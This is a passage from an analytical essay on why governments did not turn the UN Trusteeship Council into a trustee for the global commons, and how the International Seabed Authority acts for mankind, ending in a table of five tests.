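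Such a body could hold hearings, publish reports, invite scientists and campaigners to speak, and ask governments to account for what they do at sea or in orbit. It could not make them reply, because the Assembly can only make recommendations to states on such matters. The Assembly could also close it easily, by resolution. At the same meeting in 1995, the Assembly elected members to another of its bodies, the World Food Council, but left several seats empty because regional groups had not put forward enough candidates. It abolished that council by resolution the following year.

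### An old organ or a new one

If the Charter needs amending, governments might do better to design a new body. They would not have to adapt rules written for colonial administrators, or explain why an institution with the Trusteeship Council's history should look after the property of mankind. Annan himself wrote of "a new high-level council" in the 1998 UN note.

Giving the Trusteeship Council new members and functions requires the same 129 votes and 129 ratifications as creating a new principal organ, which Gautam stressed would be hard. Reusing the Council therefore has very little legal advantage. The advantage is mostly political, because some governments that would resist a seventh principal organ might accept a new purpose for an existing one.

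Supporters reply that a principal organ has more standing. Under the Charter, the Secretary-General acts as Secretary-General at all its meetings, it has permanently assigned staff, and no resolution can abolish it. This is a good reason to prefer a principal organ to a subsidiary one, but a new principal organ would have the same standing, so it is not a reason to choose the Trusteeship Council in particular.

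Status as a principal organ may also matter less than its supporters hope. It did not enable the Trusteeship Council to prevent nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands. The Human Rights Council is only a subsidiary organ, but it appoints investigators and reviews every UN member's human rights record. A subsidiary body could do nearly everything required of the forum Annan described, which would deliberate and give guidance. The General Assembly could have created one at any time since he made his proposal in 1997, by a vote that no permanent member could veto, so the difficulty of amending the Charter does not fully explain why it has not.

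## Why governments did not take up the 1997 proposal

Governments never voted on Annan's plan to turn the Council into their forum for the global commons. They postponed it, Annan referred it to an expert group, and the group left it for later meetings. In July 1999 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the group's work that did not mention the plan. Nobody announced a decision or gave official reasons, so any explanation must rely on what people said at the time and what governments agreed to instead.

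### The first reactions

One early critic, Jeffrey Laurenti, ran policy studies at UNA-USA, an American association that supports the UN. He admired most of Annan's reform report. In *Renewing the United Nations*, Laurenti (1997) reviewed the report's 29 actions, which Annan could take himself, and its 16 recommendations to governments. The trusteeship proposal was in neither group because Annan had put it at the end, among ideas for the next century, which left the Assembly with nothing definite to accept or reject.

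Laurenti thought the proposal looked like "a slow starter", and reported that even people who wanted vigorous action on the environment were sceptical. Supporters usually argued that an organ named in the Charter would give the environment more prominence. Laurenti replied that the UN pays attention to a body when the media care about its subject, whatever its legal status. He wrote that if governments had to amend the Charter anyway, they might as well create a body suited to the job. He added that the idea of common areas could still arouse fierce ideological resistance, as the long fight in the United States over the Law of the Sea Convention had shown.

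The Group of 77, the developing countries' negotiating bloc at the UN, commissioned its own assessment of Annan's report from the South Centre, a think tank those countries run in Geneva. *A Commentary on "Renewing the United Nations"* expresses suspicion of much of the report. It argues that a few rich countries were using the UN's shortage of money to shrink it, and that the plans on human rights and humanitarian crises could reduce the sovereignty of poor countries but not of powerful ones.

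The South Centre called the trusteeship proposal important and wanted to expand it. It advised developing countries to make sure that the mandate was not too narrow, and suggested that the Council act "in defence of the public good and public interest". Its reservation was about the new Council's role as a link between the UN and civil society. Annan's definition of civil society included business, and the South Centre feared that large Western companies would gain a way into the UN "via the back door".

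Developing countries formed a large majority of the Assembly, so they had the votes to act on this advice, but they do not seem to have done so. When South Africa spoke for the Group of 77 and the Non-Aligned Movement in November 1998, it asked for open negotiations without a deadline, and the press summary of its remarks does not mention trusteeship.

### Töpfer's Task Force

The proposal was still before the General Assembly on 19 December 1997, according to the UN press office (United Nations, 1997). During that session, governments postponed it to the next session, along with proposals for a special "Millennium Assembly" in 2000 and for "sunset" clauses that would give new UN programmes an expiry date.

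In a short note on trusteeship dated 31 March 1998, Annan referred the matter to the Task Force on Environment and Human Settlements, which held its first meeting the next day. Klaus Töpfer, a former German environment minister who had just become head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), chaired the Task Force.

Several of the 21 members, including Strong, knew the subject well. Tommy Koh of Singapore had presided over the end of the Law of the Sea negotiations, and Michael Zammit Cutajar, who ran the secretariat of the climate convention, was Maltese. John Ashe was a diplomat from Antigua and Barbuda, which had asked in 1996 for the Council's abolition. But they met only four times, in fewer than eleven weeks, and had much else to do. Their terms of reference, printed in the United Nations' *Environment and human settlements* (1998), called for a review of the UN's environmental machinery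 and UNEP's place at the head of it, and do not mention the Council.

The last four paragraphs of the Task Force's report appear under the heading "Possible role of a reconstituted United Nations Trusteeship Council". The first repeats Annan's proposal, the next two describe plans for the Millennium Assembly, and the fourth describes a review of UNEP that was already under way. None of them evaluates the proposal.

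Annan had offered the Task Force the chance to develop his proposal, but the Task Force passed it on in the last of its 24 recommendations. This asked Töpfer to consult governments, campaigners and companies about environmental institutions for the next century, and to end the consultations with a two-day forum just before the next meeting of UNEP's Governing Council. The forum would send ideas to the Governing Council and the Millennium Assembly, "including the possible future role of the Trusteeship Council".

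At a press briefing on 1 July, Töpfer said that the group had made no final recommendation on the Council and saw an advantage in flexibility, according to a summary by the United Nations (1998). He called the group's conclusions evolutionary, not revolutionary. In *United Nations Task Force on Environment and Human Settlements*, Töpfer (1998) explained that the group had looked for practical steps that governments could take in the short to medium term and would probably agree on. This is the closest thing to a stated reason for leaving the Council aside, though he was describing the whole report.

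The Task Force largely shared Annan's diagnosis. It found overlaps and gaps throughout the UN's environmental work, and complained that ministers went to so many scattered meetings that they could not get the "big picture". Its remedies were different:

- environment ministers would meet every year in a global forum, built around UNEP's Governing Council, and review progress under all the main environmental treaties;
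- every UN member would have a seat on the Governing Council, which then had 58;
- UN agencies would coordinate their work in an environmental management group under UNEP's head;
- the treaties' secretariats would move closer together, with broader "umbrella" treaties as a distant aim;
- campaigners, scientists and companies would hold their own meetings alongside the ministers' and discuss the results with them.

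Together these would have provided much of what Annan wanted from the Council, including high-level debate, a broad view and a link with civil society. They did not cover outer space or include the idea that governments hold anything in trust.

Annan sent the plan for a high-level council for the global environment to a group led by UNEP's head, Töpfer, with instructions to make UNEP more effective. The group was unlikely to champion a rival institution that would have stood above UNEP. There is no sign that Töpfer worked against the plan, and he said that the group had accepted its report unanimously.

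Annan sent the report to the Assembly on 6 October with 53 paragraphs of his own, in which he supported the recommendations but never named the Council. The Task Force had used the Council's name as a heading, but Annan used "Future initiatives", and he left the clause about the Council out of his summary of the final recommendation. His March note was still on the Assembly's agenda as a separate document, so he had not withdrawn the proposal, but he had stopped drawing attention to it only fifteen months after he first made it.

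### Four speeches in November 1998

The Assembly discussed the package on the afternoon of 23 November and at both meetings on 25 November. Twenty-seven delegations spoke, some of them for large groups. The press summaries of the first two meetings contain no speaker's view on trusteeship (United Nations, 1998; United Nations, *Assembly Urges Nations of Zone of Peace and Cooperation of South Atlantic*, 1998). All four delegations known to have addressed trusteeship spoke at the last meeting, which a third press release covers (United Nations, 1998).

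Russia made the fullest case against the proposal. Its delegate, Nikolai Tchoulkov, found the idea "rather arguable" because it meant eliminating one principal organ and establishing another, which would take more than a slight adjustment to the Charter. He argued that the subjects were so global that lawyers would struggle to list the new body's functions, and that it would duplicate the work of other bodies and weaken their authority. He also thought that a "high-level" council implied that other intergovernmental organisations would be subordinate to it.

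Mexico objected that the existing treaties and institutions for the environment and shared areas were sufficient, worked reasonably well, and could make any necessary adjustments themselves. It saw no need for constitutional reform.

Cameroon responded most favourably to the proposal. It agreed with Annan that common interests grow as nations become more interdependent, and that common trusteeship, through appropriate structures, was therefore warranted. It asked the Assembly to consider the legal and political implications and the possible overlap with other bodies. The Philippines said only that governments should consider the proposal thoroughly.

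Malta is not on the list of speakers for the debate, although the agenda included "a new concept of trusteeship". It had pursued the idea at the UN for years, and Guido de Marco, who had launched it there, had returned as foreign minister that September after two years in opposition. Other governments had little reason to argue for the idea if Malta would not.

The Millennium Assembly, which governments had postponed along with the trusteeship proposal, received far more attention. Fourteen of the 27 speakers discussed it, and many suggested a theme or ways to prepare for it. *Informal Briefing Note* (Ivers, 1998) summarised the three days for the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a news service that follows environmental diplomacy closely, and did not mention trusteeship. Short summaries can miss a sentence in a long speech, so one or two other delegations may have mentioned trusteeship, but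 the summaries are less likely to have missed a campaign for it.

### What the Assembly adopted

Eight months later, on 28 July 1999, the Assembly adopted resolution 53/242, the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on environment and human settlements* (1999). The Assembly supported the environmental management group and welcomed the annual ministers' forum, which first met in Malmö, Sweden, the following year. It also backed closer links among the treaties, provided that each treaty's parties could still make their own decisions.

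Neither the Trusteeship Council nor universal membership of UNEP's Governing Council appears in the resolution. Canada had supported universal membership, but Australia, Japan and the European Union had thought it costly or unwieldy. The Assembly also rejected some of the Task Force's advice outright. The Task Force had wanted one person to run both UNEP and the UN's human settlements agency, but the Assembly asked for separate heads. When the Task Force suggested that UNEP learn to identify potential environmental conflicts, the Assembly replied that UNEP should not become involved in identifying, preventing or resolving conflicts.

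Annan had complained that the world had no high-level forum for the environment and common areas. The Assembly in effect answered him in its resolution by insisting that the Commission on Sustainable Development remain the "main forum for high-level policy debate" in its field. Most governments evidently thought they already had such a forum, or something close to it.

The Task Force had also sent the question to the Millennium Assembly. In their declaration there in September 2000, world leaders promised to strengthen the General Assembly, the Security Council, the Economic and Social Council and the International Court of Justice, but did not mention the Trusteeship Council. After that, it was mainly specialists who discussed the question. In March 2002, the United Nations' two-page *Draft report* (2002) on the session of the Special Committee on the Charter still had a heading for proposals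 about the Trusteeship Council.

### Testing the explanations

People have offered at least six reasons for the proposal's failure: the need to amend the Charter, duplication, cost, fear for sovereignty and resources, the Council's colonial associations, and the lack of any government willing to work for it. Most are plausible, so it helps to look at similar bodies that governments did create. Governments created all the bodies below by resolution, without amending the Charter.

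| Body | Created | What it replaced | Who had asked for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal consultative process on the oceans | November 1999 | Nothing | Commission on Sustainable Development |
| Peacebuilding Commission, which advises on recovery after wars | December 2005 | Nothing | World leaders, September 2005 |
| Human Rights Council | March 2006 | Commission on Human Rights | World leaders, September 2005 |
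| UN Environment Assembly, in which every UN member has a seat | March 2013 | UNEP's Governing Council | Governments at the Rio summit, June 2012 |
| High-level Political Forum on Sustainable Development | July 2013 | Commission on Sustainable Development | Governments at the Rio summit, June 2012 |

The comparison can show that an obstacle did not stop governments elsewhere, but not that the same obstacle had no effect in 1998. Four of the five cases also come from later years, when the politics were different.

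The explanation critics gave most clearly was the difficulty of amending the UN Charter. Laurenti, Russia and Mexico all cited it, and no amendment could take effect without Russia's ratification. The timing was also poor. On the morning of 23 November 1998, a few hours before the trusteeship debate opened, the Assembly had been considering how to handle enlargement of the Security Council. One draft stated that even a resolution with implications for the Charter needed the votes of two thirds of all UN members (United Nations, 1998). Governments already engaged in that dispute were unlikely to start a second amendment for a dormant organ.

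This explains well why governments did not repurpose the Council, but not why they did not create another forum for the commons by resolution, as they had created all five bodies in the table. Guterres's later proposal for a separate forum on future generations also failed, although it did not require a Charter amendment.

The need to amend the Charter may have hurt the proposal indirectly. Because Annan had tied his forum to the Council, a delegate could reject both on that ground. The forum could then be considered on its own only if someone proposed it separately, and nobody did.

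There is stronger evidence that governments were concerned about duplication. Russia, Mexico and Cameroon all raised it, although they were on opposite sides of the question, and Annan had said that a new council must avoid it. The Assembly acted on the same concern when it protected the Commission on Sustainable Development. Töpfer also told reporters that environment ministers already had more meetings than they could attend, and his group wanted to cut them to one a year.

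The bodies that governments created later mostly filled a gap or replaced an old body. No UN body had been responsible for countries emerging from war before governments created the Peacebuilding Commission, and three of the other four new bodies took over from old ones. Annan's forum would have entered a field that already had many bodies. It would have replaced only the old Trusteeship Council, which had no work to hand over and no budget to free up.

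The consultative process on the oceans is probably the most informative case, because governments accepted some duplication when they created it. The Assembly set it up only four months after resolution 53/242, although it already debated the oceans every year and the Law of the Sea Convention had its own institutions. The new process overlapped with both, but it lasted about a week a year, covered one subject and existed to help the Assembly with its own debate. Governments would accept a forum for one part of the commons, but they did not want a single body above all the others, which was what Annan had thought was missing.

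It is harder to judge whether cost was a reason. The UN was short of money, largely because the United States was not paying its dues in full, and Laurenti doubted that governments would provide the $1 billion Annan wanted for an emergency credit fund. In the 1998 debate, the American delegate praised a budget $100 million lower and a staff 14 per cent smaller. Japan objected to the expense of holding the ministers' forum away from Nairobi and of giving every state a seat on UNEP's board.

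Yet no delegation is on record as calling the trusteeship proposal too expensive. The Assembly approved the ministers' forum despite its cost. It also created the Peacebuilding Commission in December 2005, in the same week that it limited the Secretary-General's spending for the first half of 2006 under American pressure. Shortage of money made governments reluctant to add new bodies, but they still created the ones they wanted.

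Little public evidence supports the common explanation that governments feared for their sovereignty. Russia's remark about subordination concerned international organisations, not states. The South Centre, which worried about sovereignty throughout its commentary, saw no threat to it in this proposal. Resolution 53/242 is better evidence of such fear, because in it the Assembly kept UNEP out of conflicts and protected the treaty parties' right to decide. But in 2006 governments created the Human Rights Council, which examines how every state treats its own citizens. That intrudes on sovereignty far more than a discussion of the high seas would.

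Fear over resources is a separate matter, because the Human Rights Council has no fish or minerals to share out. Laurenti's comment about American hostility to common areas suggests that this fear played a part. So does the 2023 treaty on marine life beyond national jurisdiction. After many years of negotiation, governments created another conference of parties instead of giving the task to a central UN body. A state with a large fishing fleet or a space industry had reason to prefer separate treaties, because it could decline to join them. No such state is known to have given that reason for opposing Annan's plan in 1998.

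The weakest explanation is that governments objected to trusteeship's colonial associations. No speaker in the press summaries raised this objection. Cameroon, the most favourable of the four delegations, had more experience of the Council than almost any other state in the room, because most of its territory had been a trust territory under French administration and the rest under British. The South Centre, which advised mainly former colonies, liked the idea. If the word "trusteeship" had been the problem, governments could have created the forum under another name.

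The remaining explanation is that the proposal lacked an active sponsor. Governments at a summit asked for each of the four later bodies before the Assembly created it, and diplomats then spent months negotiating the details. The trusteeship proposal had Strong, an adviser, and Annan, who did not pursue it further. As far as the published documents show, no group of states drafted a resolution for it. Its original sponsor did not speak.

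This explanation is nearly circular on its own, but it becomes more useful when considered together with duplication. Governments that cared about the environment could work for a stronger UNEP, a ministers' forum or a better treaty, each of which promised a definite result on acceptable terms. A forum for all the commons offered each state only a small benefit. It would have needed a sponsor willing to do a lot of work for a benefit that everyone else would share, which is a familiar problem in managing a commons.

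The documents therefore support concerns about duplicating existing bodies and the lack of a sponsor as reasons why no forum of any kind emerged. They also support the difficulty of amending the UN Charter as a reason why the Trusteeship Council was not given the role. Concerns about cost and fears about resources are compatible with the documents, but hardly anyone stated them. There is slightly more evidence for broader concerns about sovereignty, and almost no evidence, at least for these years, that memories of colonialism played a part.

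### What the archives could settle

Governments do not always give their real reasons in public. A delegate who objects that a proposal overlaps with the work of existing bodies may be under instructions to protect a fishing fleet. Governments' private papers from 1998 and 1999 are now old enough for many archives to have opened them, and a few would be especially useful for learning the real reasons.

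The minutes of the Task Force's four meetings, and earlier drafts of its last section, would show whether the members argued about the Council or ran out of time. Strong's papers, which are at Harvard, may contain some of these records. Annan's files for the summer of 1998 should show who replaced the Council's name with "Future initiatives". An official might have been tidying a heading, or a permanent member might have complained, and the two would explain the proposal's failure quite differently.

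Drafts of resolution 53/242 matter even more. If one delegation proposed a sentence on trusteeship and another struck it out, the opponent's instructions from its capital would probably show why. If no draft contained such a sentence, it would be very hard to dispute that the idea lacked a sponsor. American and Russian files would be the first place to look for worries about resources. Malta's files would show whether de Marco, back in office after two years, decided not to raise his old idea that November or just had more urgent things to do.

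## Whether a trustee can be made answerable to humanity

Even if governments had sponsored Annan's plan in 1998 and found the votes for it, they would still have had to settle what a trustee for humanity must do and who could complain if it did something else. Malta based its case on the idea of trust but said little about either question, and Annan used the word even more loosely.

### The parts of a trust

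Malta's ambassador took the term "trustee" from English law, which defines it fairly exactly. Somebody hands property to a trustee, who becomes its legal owner but must use it for the good of a beneficiary. The trustee may not profit from the position, must take reasonable care of the property, must be fair between beneficiaries, and must keep accounts and show them on request. A beneficiary who thinks the trustee has broken these duties can go to court, which can replace the trustee or make them repay the loss.

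Proposals for a trustee of the commons tend to leave out a court that could enforce the trustee's duties. Lord Justice Millett explained why this matters in *Armitage v Nurse*, a 1997 English appeal: "If the beneficiaries have no rights enforceable against the trustees there are no trusts." By that standard, a body that nobody can take to court is not a trustee, even if it has that title and promises to act as one.

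A trust can have beneficiaries who have not yet been born. English judges can appoint someone to represent unborn grandchildren, and since 1958 they have been able to approve changes to a trust on behalf of the unborn, provided the changes benefit them. The beneficiaries also don't have to be particular people. A charity for the relief of poverty can continue forever even though no poor person has a right to a share, because the Attorney General can sue its trustees on the public's behalf.

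A trust for all mankind would resemble a charity more than a family trust, so humanity's size and the fact that most of it is unborn do not rule out the idea. But in common-law countries an attorney general can take a charity's trustees to court. No official has that role for humanity, and the International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states.

Most of these parts existed for the trust territories, though some were weak. Each territory was a definite place with a written agreement, and its inhabitants were identifiable people who could petition the UN. Trusteeship also ended when the people of a territory governed themselves, much as a child's trust ends when the child grows up. Ending it therefore meant asking the inhabitants what they wanted, in several cases through a vote that the UN observed.

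Humanity will never become independent of its trustee as a trust territory could, or hold a plebiscite on whether to dismiss it. A trustee for the atmosphere could therefore continue indefinitely without having to hold such a vote.

### The charge of paternalism

Some critics think trusteeship was wrong even where all the parts existed. William Bain, a scholar of international relations, makes this case in *Between Anarchy and Society* (2003). One of his starting points is Edmund Burke's 1783 attack on the East India Company, in which Burke told the House of Commons that power over other people is a trust, and that "it is of the very essence of every trust to be rendered accountable". But Burke wanted the Company to be accountable to Parliament in London, and the Indians it ruled had no say in this.

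Bain argues that in every trusteeship, one party claims to know what is good for another and to have a right to act on that knowledge, which is incompatible with treating the other as an equal who can choose. Because Bain objects to the relationship itself, the objection applies even to a trustee who means well and behaves well.

Ralph Wilde, an international lawyer at University College London, reaches a similar conclusion in *International Territorial Administration* (2008). He groups the UN's administrations in Kosovo and East Timor with colonial rule, the League of Nations' mandates and the trust territories. In 1960 the General Assembly declared that a people's lack of preparation must never be a pretext for delaying its independence. In Wilde's reading, this removed the justification for trusteeship, because a people's right to freedom no longer depended on whether others judged it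 ready.

The critics can also point to what the trustees gained from trusteeship. The United States had its bases and test sites in the Pacific. Australia, which governed Nauru on behalf of itself, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, mined the island's phosphate, and Australian and New Zealand farmers bought the fertiliser cheaply.

Defenders reply that a state with a duty to report is in a different position from a colonial power without one. Susan Pedersen's history of the League's mandates, *The Guardians* (2015), finds that the territories' rulers had to explain themselves in public every year to people who could quote the rules back at them, though it does not find that the territories were better governed than ordinary colonies. The UN system went further. In 1954 a UN mission to Tanganyika suggested that the territory could govern itself within 20 to 25 years. Britain objected to any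 timetable, but Julius Nyerere came to New York the next year to argue for one, with the mission's official report to support him. Tanganyika was independent by the end of 1961, though Britain might well have left by then anyway.

Nauru is the best example because the beneficiary eventually sued its trustee. It became independent in 1968 and took Australia to the International Court of Justice in 1989 over land that mining had ruined under trusteeship. Australia argued that the UN had closed the matter when it ended the trusteeship. The Court disagreed in 1992, noting that Nauru's head chief had raised the damaged land before the Trusteeship Council in 1967. Australia settled the next year for 107 million Australian dollars. The Council had done little about the complaint beyond recording it, but that record later helped Nauru answer Australia's argument. Still, the Nauruans could not sue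 their trustee until they had a state of their own.

Outsiders who tried to sue on a territory's behalf did worse. In 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia sued South Africa at the International Court of Justice over its rule in South West Africa. Six years later the judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided that the two countries had no legal interest of their own at stake. The Court said international law did not then let any member of a community sue to defend a public interest. It has since let Belgium sue Senegal under the Convention against Torture, and the Gambia sue Myanmar under the Genocide Convention, because every party to those treaties has an interest in their being kept. Such suits are the closest thing humanity has to an attorney general, but only states can bring them, and only against a state that has accepted the Court's jurisdiction.

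The reply to Bain and Wilde is therefore fair for trust territories but harder to apply to the commons. The governments that criticised Britain over Tanganyika did not govern it and lost nothing by complaining. But every government uses the atmosphere, and most have ships or satellites, so few outsiders are left to object.

The charge of paternalism still applies to the seabed, though it may look weaker because nobody lives there. Somebody has to decide whether humanity would rather have the metals or leave the sea floor alone, and both sides say they speak for humanity. A trustee that picks one side is deciding for a beneficiary who cannot challenge the decision, which is what Bain objects to.

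### The body that acts for mankind

The International Seabed Authority in Kingston, Jamaica, already has the job of acting for humanity. It was created by the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which came into force on 16 November 1994, six days after the Security Council ended the last trusteeship. Article 137 forbids any state to claim the deep seabed, which the convention calls the Area, and vests all rights in its resources in "mankind as a whole, on whose behalf the Authority shall act". Article 140 requires that mining benefit all humanity, with particular regard to developing states and to peoples who do not yet govern themselves, and that the Authority provide for fair sharing of the money.

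Article 153 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (United Nations, 1982) gives the International Seabed Authority powers unlike any the Trusteeship Council had. The Authority organises and controls all mining of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. A company needs a contract with the Authority and the sponsorship of a state that has joined the Convention, and the Authority may inspect any mining installation there.

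The Convention also created the Enterprise, an arm of the Authority that would mine the seabed directly for mankind. The Authority sets aside "reserved areas" for the Enterprise and for developing countries, so some of the seabed is literally held in trust. The Enterprise has never mined anything and still has only an interim director-general.

Under Article 157, member states act through the Authority, so the trustees are governments, as in Annan's plan. Every member state sits in the Authority's assembly and has one vote. Much of the power lies with a 36-member council (separate from the Trusteeship Council), whose seats are divided among five groups. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) lists these as large consumers of the minerals, large investors in seabed mining, large exporters from mines on land, developing states with special interests, and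 members chosen for geographical balance. The council elects a Legal and Technical Commission, which now has 41 members, to examine applications and contractors' reports.

Industrial states disliked the Convention's original terms, and the United States refused to sign it in 1982. Governments rewrote those terms in the United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, which prevails wherever it conflicts with the Convention. The Agreement's preamble cites "market-oriented approaches".

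| | Convention of 1982 | After the 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A ceiling on nickel, calculated from the trend in world consumption, with 38,000 tonnes reserved for the Enterprise | No ceiling |
| Technology | Miners had to make theirs available to the Enterprise on commercial terms | The Enterprise buys on the open market or gets it through joint ventures |
| The Enterprise | Member states would finance its first mine | No duty to finance one; it must start with joint ventures |
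| Review | A conference 15 years after commercial mining began, to ask among other things whether mankind had benefited | Optional, on the council's recommendation |
| Votes in the council | Two thirds, three quarters or consensus, depending on the subject | Two thirds if consensus fails, but a majority of any one chamber can block |
| Reserved influence | A seat for the largest consumer | A seat for the state that had the largest economy in 1994, if it joins |

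The chambers matter most because a majority in any one of them can block a decision. Consumers, investors and exporters each have a chamber of four seats, and the developing states from the other two groups form a fourth chamber. Three large investors can therefore stop a decision that the other 33 members want.

Applications to explore or mine are even easier to protect. Once the Commission recommends one, the council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority of those voting, including a majority in every chamber, so two consumers could prevent rejection even if the other 34 members voted for it. In the text reproduced by the ChanRobles Virtual Law Library, the application is approved if the council doesn't decide within a set period, normally 60 days. The council may also approve an application that the Commission has advised against, but that requires the ordinary vote for questions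 of substance.

This was partly capture by the rich, but developing countries had other reasons to accept it. An Authority without the industrial states would have had very little money and nobody to regulate. Most of those states then joined. The United States signed the Agreement in 1994, but the Senate has never approved the Convention. When members filled council seats in July 2026, Italy took one on the understanding that it would give up the seat if the United States joined.

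### Thirty-two years of results

The Authority has 31 active exploration contracts and has issued none for commercial mining, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Interest in Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction*. Seventeen of the 31 are in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico where potato-sized nodules contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. No company has yet applied to the Authority to mine.

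The "mining code" is half finished. Between 2000 and 2012, members agreed rules for exploring three kinds of deposit. In July 2026 they were still negotiating the rules for commercial mining, using the third revision of a consolidated draft. By then 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a precautionary pause, while other countries and several contractors complained of the delay.

The Authority has shared no mining revenue because there has been none. So far, developing countries have mostly received training places, which contractors provide. Members have not settled how they would divide any revenue. The Authority's finance committee is working on a "common heritage fund", while Costa Rica, Brazil and others want every option studied before any mining begins.

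The Authority may have little revenue to share. The campaign group Oceans North told delegates about an economic study in which mines on land would lose $1.9 billion in a peak year of seabed production, far more than the Authority would earn that year. As trustee, the Authority could end up owing compensation to some of its poorer beneficiaries.

Three decades without mining or revenue would be a good record for a trustee of the seabed if the scientists who fear irreversible damage from mining are right. But the Authority did not choose this outcome, which resulted mostly from metal prices, technology and disagreement among members.

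It is easier to judge how the Authority supervises the companies that are exploring. It gets most of its information from them. In January 2026 its Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, wrote to 21 contractors to ask about anything that might put them in breach of their obligations. All 21 replied that they had nothing to report, and two added that she had no right to ask. In July the Commission's chair told members that many contractors needed to explain better how their studies would help assess the damage from mining, and that many were spending far less on exploration than they had projected.

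Members do not scrutinise the Authority much either. Article 154 requires a review of the whole system every five years. In 2024 members could not agree to begin the second review, and in 2025 they put it off again, with several preferring to finish the mining code first. Only 85 member states, about half, attended the assembly in July 2026. Forty-nine members were at least two years behind with their dues, and six of those had never paid anything.

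Campaigners, scientists and Indigenous groups can attend as observers and speak, often at length and bluntly, but they cannot vote. In the last hour of its July session, the council passed several decisions that it had discussed only behind closed doors, and one observer complained about the "normalization of closed-door meetings" on humanity's property. Japan proposed that the Authority consider financial contributions from observers, and later specified that these would be voluntary. Ireland thought even voluntary contributions would set a very bad precedent.

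The Authority does have a court, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. It is open to states that have joined the Convention, the Authority, the Enterprise and the contractors, but not to other individuals or to campaign groups such as Greenpeace. In a 2011 opinion the Chamber suggested that the Authority, acting for mankind, might be able to claim compensation for environmental damage, and that each member state might too, but nobody has yet tried.

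In 2026 two subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, asked the Chamber to suspend an inquiry into whether they had broken their contracts. One of them, Nauru Ocean Resources, is sponsored by Nauru, which once sued its own trustee and is now called Naoero at the Authority. On 18 July the Chamber told the Authority to explain its procedure to the companies, and told both sides not to aggravate the dispute. Within a week the council had extended Nauru Ocean Resources' exploration contract, though many members stressed that this did not prejudge the inquiry. The extension drew criticism, as the title of Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) indicates.

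### Licences from Washington

The inquiry began because the parent company had gone to a different regulator. On 24 April 2025, President Trump ordered American officials to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters. Within days, The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) under the US Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980. The order seems to include passages on international waters because the company lobbied for them, according to ASIL Insights (2025), a series from the American Society of International Law.

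The same article argues that the order departs less from past practice than it appears to. The 1980 law was part of an arrangement under which industrial states recognised one another's seabed licences outside the Convention. NOAA issued four exploration licences in 1984, and Lockheed Martin still holds two of them, as CSIS's *Between rocks and a hard place* notes, though the company has shown little interest in using them. The scale is new, and the other industrial states now side with the Authority. The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, an analysis by Mongabay from October 2026, found that American licences and applications in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone cover about half as much seabed as the Authority has designated for mining there. Some overlap with the Authority's contract areas, and about 80,000 square kilometres overlap with areas it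 has reserved for the Enterprise.

The United States told the Authority in July that it had approved no applications. NOAA has since certified The Metals Company's application to explore, an early step in licensing, and the Center for Biological Diversity and another conservation group sued on 30 September, according to the Center's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The groups say NOAA withheld documents that the public had a right to see. The company said on 9 November that it expected a decision by mid-December on both its exploration licence and its commercial mining permit, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

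In a separate sale on 19 November, the US government auctioned two leases off American Samoa. A private company bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres, according to *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026). The Authority has no say over this seabed because it is under US jurisdiction. A few days before the sale, a federal court had found that a government agency had not properly assessed the risk to protected species, according to *US moves ahead with first deep-sea mining leases* (Seas At Risk, 2026).

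These lawsuits show a weakness in the international system. An American conservation group can sue its own government over mining in the middle of the Pacific, but it could not bring a similar case against the Authority, which is supposed to act on its behalf.

The United States and the Authority disagree about whether a state outside the Convention may mine the deep seabed on its own. Carvalho says that any mining outside the Authority would violate international law, and members have repeatedly affirmed its exclusive mandate. The United States has long held that such a state may mine there as a freedom of the high seas. *The race to mine the seabed* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, describes the American rules as a parallel framework and warns investors about the uncertainty. The members have the better argument on the treaty's wording, since Article 137 refers to every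 state, not only those that joined. But a treaty does not normally bind a state that has refused it, so they must show that the principle has become customary law, and the United States has objected for decades.

Whoever is right, the Authority cannot stop an American ship, but it could make the minerals hard to sell. Under Article 137, members must also not recognise rights over minerals taken outside the system, and more than 170 members could close many ports and refineries to those minerals. The Metals Company's parent is Canadian, and the mining ship it commissioned belongs to Allseas, which is based in Switzerland. Both countries are members. The Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, a group of environmental organisations, has urged governments to stop their citizens and companies from taking part, and suggested examining whether the Authority could blacklist those that do.

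The July agenda of the International Seabed Authority's assembly included a proposal to ask the Chamber about the legal implications of mining by states outside the Convention (International Seabed Authority, 2026). Members could not agree on whether to ask or what to ask. Malta will lead work on draft questions before the next session in 2027, by which time The Metals Company may have its permit.

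### Five tests

A body that claims to be humanity's trustee should pass five tests, which are based on the parts of a trust and on the problems these two institutions have had.

| Test | Trusteeship Council, to 1994 | Seabed Authority, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It lawfully controls the thing it holds | No. The administering states governed the territories | Yes as far as its members are concerned; the United States disputes it |
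| It has information that does not come from those it supervises | Some, from petitions and missions | Some. It may inspect, but relies mainly on contractors' data |
| It can enforce its decisions | No. It could only recommend | Partly. It can penalise a contractor, and end a contract after serious and persistent violations, but has no hold on a company licensed elsewhere |
| Beneficiaries can object, and somebody must answer | They could petition, but often got little in reply | Observers can speak, but only states, contractors and the Authority's own bodies can sue |
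| Its strongest members cannot turn it to their own ends | Weak. The United States had a veto over the terms for the Pacific Islands | Weak. Three or four states can block the council |

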